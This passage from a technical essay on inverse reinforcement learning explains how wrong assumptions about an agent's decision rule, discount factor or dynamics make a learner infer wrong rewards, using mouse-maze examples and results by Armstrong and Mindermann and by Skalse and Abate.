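At best, the learner's consistent set ends up empty. Suppose it assumes $\gamma = 0.9$ when the true value is 0.8. From the two-arm mazes, it infers that the ratio is at least 0.314. When the mouse, whose true ratio is 0.1, then accepts the gamble at $p = 0.2$, the learner infers that the ratio is also at most 0.2. No reward fits both results, so the learner knows that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is the discount factor, the mouse's view of probability or a slip. Without the gamble, the learner has a narrow range that excludes the true ratio, and every repetition of the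 two-arm trials confirms that range.

A learner that expects noise doesn't get even this warning, because no behaviour is impossible under a Boltzmann-rational model. Some reward always fits better than the rest, and more data make the learner more certain of it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) points out that people deviate from rationality systematically, and that repeating the same mistake misleads a learner that treats mistakes as noise. The learner can guard against this by checking whether its best reward predicts the agent's choices as well as it should if the model were right.

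Changing the environment creates a further risk, because the agent may not know about the change. Suppose a mouse with a ratio of 0.6 has learned that x is three steps further away than y, and the learner then opens a short cut that makes the distances equal. Until the mouse discovers the short cut, it keeps going to y, because 0.6 is more than $0.8^3 = 0.512$, and the learner wrongly concludes that the mouse likes y at least as much as x. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work by Freedman and colleagues on learners that are wrong about which options a person is choosing from, which can lead to catastrophic errors.

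### Preferences and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner can't infer both the decision rule and the reward from behaviour without further assumptions. They call the decision rule a *planner*, which is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The learner observes the policy and searches for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward, because the agent's planner might ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. A result by Everitt and colleagues then implies that, whatever policy a machine follows, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

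Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve this problem. In every maze, a mouse that loves x and plans perfectly behaves exactly like a mouse that hates x and always picks the worst plan. The gamble could distinguish two discount factors only because the learner had already ruled out every other way of planning.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Any such program can also produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra instructions are enough to turn a program for the policy into one for any of three absurd explanations, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be. The first combines the planner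 that ignores rewards with a reward of 0 everywhere. The second combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The third reverses both the planner and the reward of the second.

The true explanation also has a reversed version, in which every reward is negated and the planner negates the rewards again before using them. The program for this version is about as long as the original, so a preference for simplicity barely helps the learner tell what the mouse wants from what it wants to avoid.

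The argument has two weaknesses. First, "about as long" allows for a constant that depends on the programming language. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits would make one twin about 1,000 times more probable than the other, and the proof doesn't establish which twin is shorter. Second, Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a full account of human irrationality needs a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the account would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If the conjecture is false, simplicity no longer counts against the true explanation, but the reversed twin is still about as simple.

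But modest assumptions about the planner still let the learner infer much about the rewards. Suppose the learner assumes that, at equal distances, the mouse goes more often to the square it likes better. This excludes the reversed twin and the planner that ignores rewards, and lets the learner rank all the squares by comparing them in pairs. If it also assumes that the mouse compares gambles by their expected reward and picks the better option more often, it can use a series of gambles to work out the rewards up to units and zero point. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) gives conditions under which a person's exact preferences can be identified from one-off decisions under uncertainty, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. The preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain.

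Behaviour can contradict such assumptions but cannot prove them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share many of them, because people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes and often agree. They hope that a learner given a minimal set can infer the rest from data. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step, but Skalse and Abate say this approach ran into significant practical difficulties.

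### Which errors are harmless?

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which wrong decision rules still lead to a good reward. Their most encouraging result is for a learner that assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational. The learner infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as the real agent sometimes takes every action but takes the best ones most often, however much the agent's choice probabilities differ from the Boltzmann formula. This condition is close to the modest assumption about the mouse, and Skalse and Abate prove that no weaker condition is enough.

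The result applies only to the environment where the learner observed the agent. Suppose squares x, y and z are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and a mouse picks the better of any two 60 percent of the time, regardless of the difference in value. A learner that observes all three pairings equally often and fits a Boltzmann-rational model gets the order right but places y halfway between x and z. A machine that maximizes the learned reward chooses correctly in each pairing. But if it is offered either y or a 70 percent chance of x (and otherwise z), it takes the gamble, giving up 0.9 for an expected 0.7.

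If the learner needs to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best ones, the only harmless error is a wrong temperature, and this also holds for entropy-regularised agents. A learner that assumes a perfectly optimal agent, as Amin and Singh's does, has no guarantee if the agent follows any other decision rule.

An error in the discount factor or the dynamics is never harmless in this theory, however small it is. The reason is potential shaping. A learner that assumes $\gamma = 0.81$ can't tell a reward $R$ from $R + 0.81\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. If the agent's discount factor is really 0.80, the second reward equals

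$$R + \bigl[0.80\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\bigr] + 0.01\,\Phi(s').$$

The bracket has no effect on the agent's best policy, but the last term is an extra reward for reaching $s'$. This term can be any size, because the potential can be. For example, a potential of 1,000 on one square adds a reward of 10 for entering it. Errors about how often the agent slips on the floor have a similar effect, because a given bonus for successful steps and penalty for slips cancel out at only one rate of slipping.

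These are worst cases, and they arise only when rewards can depend on the whole move. This kind of shaping can't occur if rewards depend only on the square reached and every move is possible. In the two-arm maze, assuming 0.81 instead of 0.80 changes the inferred ratio only from 0.1 to 0.114.

Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in a noisy agent's behaviour can make the learner infer a very wrong reward. As they acknowledge, their proof relies on agents with very weak preferences. For example, a mouse with a temperature of 1 that values x at 0.01 more than y chooses x 50.25 percent of the time. If that share fell to 49.75 percent, the learner would conclude that the mouse preferred y. A change this small matters little if the mouse has a strong preference.

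*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) likewise proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed decision rule can cause large errors in the reward. But it shows that if the choice probabilities are *log-concave*, which roughly means that their logarithm has a single peak as the reward varies, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the decision rule. In its experiments with several biases and environments, the reward error consistently fell as the assumed rule came closer to the real one.

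### Agents that change their minds

Studies suggest that people and animals discount the future *hyperbolically*, so that a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+ct)$ for some positive $c$, instead of $\gamma^t$. Under this rule, preferences can reverse as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits a step after that has a reward of 30. With $c = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so joining looks worthwhile. Once the person has joined, the rest of the plan is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home looks better.

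The person's behaviour depends on how they deal with the reversal. A *resolute* person joins and exercises as planned. A *naive* person joins and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that they would go home, so they never join. A learner that assumes exponential discounting, and knows that going home is worth 0, would conclude from the naive person's behaviour that they don't mind paying the fee or even enjoy it.

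Lengthening both arms of the maze by the same amount would expose hyperbolic discounting. Suppose each square gives a single reward, 1 at x and 0.5 at y, x is always three steps further away than y, and $c = 1$. When y is one step away, y is worth $0.5/2 = 0.25$ and x is worth $1/5 = 0.2$, so the mouse goes to y. When y is four steps away, y is worth 0.1 and x is worth 0.125, so it goes to x. Under exponential discounting, the common length doesn't affect which square is better, so the mouse could switch only if it were indifferent, which requires the ratio of y's reward to x's to be exactly $\gamma^3$. The same mouse also switches when x is four steps further away than y, which requires the ratio to be exactly $\gamma^4$. The ratio can't equal both, so the consistent set is empty. But a learner confident that the mouse discounts exponentially would have no reason to vary the common length.

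Even knowing the agent's true discount function isn't always enough. Skalse and Abate consider tasks that always end, with rewards that may depend on the whole move. They prove that in nearly every such environment, a noisy agent's behaviour fits rewards that have different optimal policies under exponential discounting, unless the agent's discount function and the exponential one give the same weight to a reward one step away. A machine that discounts exponentially therefore can't work out how to serve a person who discounts hyperbolically just from knowing exactly what that person does in one environment. The paper leaves for future work the case where the learner assumes the wrong discount function.

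### A bound that includes the agent's mistakes

Villin and colleagues extend their transfer theorem to an agent that acts on slightly wrong weights $\tilde\theta$ instead of its true weights $\theta$. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ be the most that the agent itself loses in any environment of the universe by doing so. After the warm-up, a machine that plans with the learned reward loses at most a constant times

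$$g_k(P)\,\beta_k^2 + \varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$$

in environment $P$. The first term is the usual one and shrinks with more data, but the second stays. With enough demonstrations, the machine's loss is thus at most of the same order as the agent's own.

A wrong temperature fits this description, because an agent that is less random than the learner assumes looks like one with larger rewards. If its true inverse temperature is $\eta'$ and the learner assumes $\eta$, then

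$$\varepsilon_{\text{mis}} \le \left(\frac{\eta'}{\eta}-1\right)^2 \max_P\,\theta^\top F_P(\theta)\,\theta.$$

In the maze where a mouse chooses between x, worth 1, and z, worth 0, suppose the learner assumes $\eta = 1$ but the true value is 1.2. The bound on the loss is then $0.2^2 \times 0.197 = 0.0079$ per trial, and the actual loss is about half of that.

However, the theorem applies only to very small mistakes. It requires the distance between $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta$, in the directions that the universe can reveal, to be at most $1/R$. In the paper's tests, this limit is about 0.000005, while the weights can have a length of up to 1.

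The same wrong weights must also fit the agent's behaviour in every environment. This excludes the mouse that picks the better square 60 percent of the time in every pairing, since no single set of rewards produces those choices in all three. It also excludes a mouse that is still learning the layout of each new maze, unless its mistakes happen to look like a consistent preference.

### Evidence from people

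Amin and Singh, Kleine Buening and colleagues, and Villin and colleagues used only simulated agents and report no tests in which people acted in environments chosen by a selection rule. People took part in the CRED study, but they only compared trajectories.

Far more evidence comes from people in environments that nobody chose for them. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning, in which Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. This shows that an inferred reward can be useful even though drivers don't follow any simple formula, but not that the method separated what drivers want from how they decide. A wrong reward paired with a wrong decision rule can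 recommend the same routes, as the machine with the wrong discount factor did in every two-arm maze.
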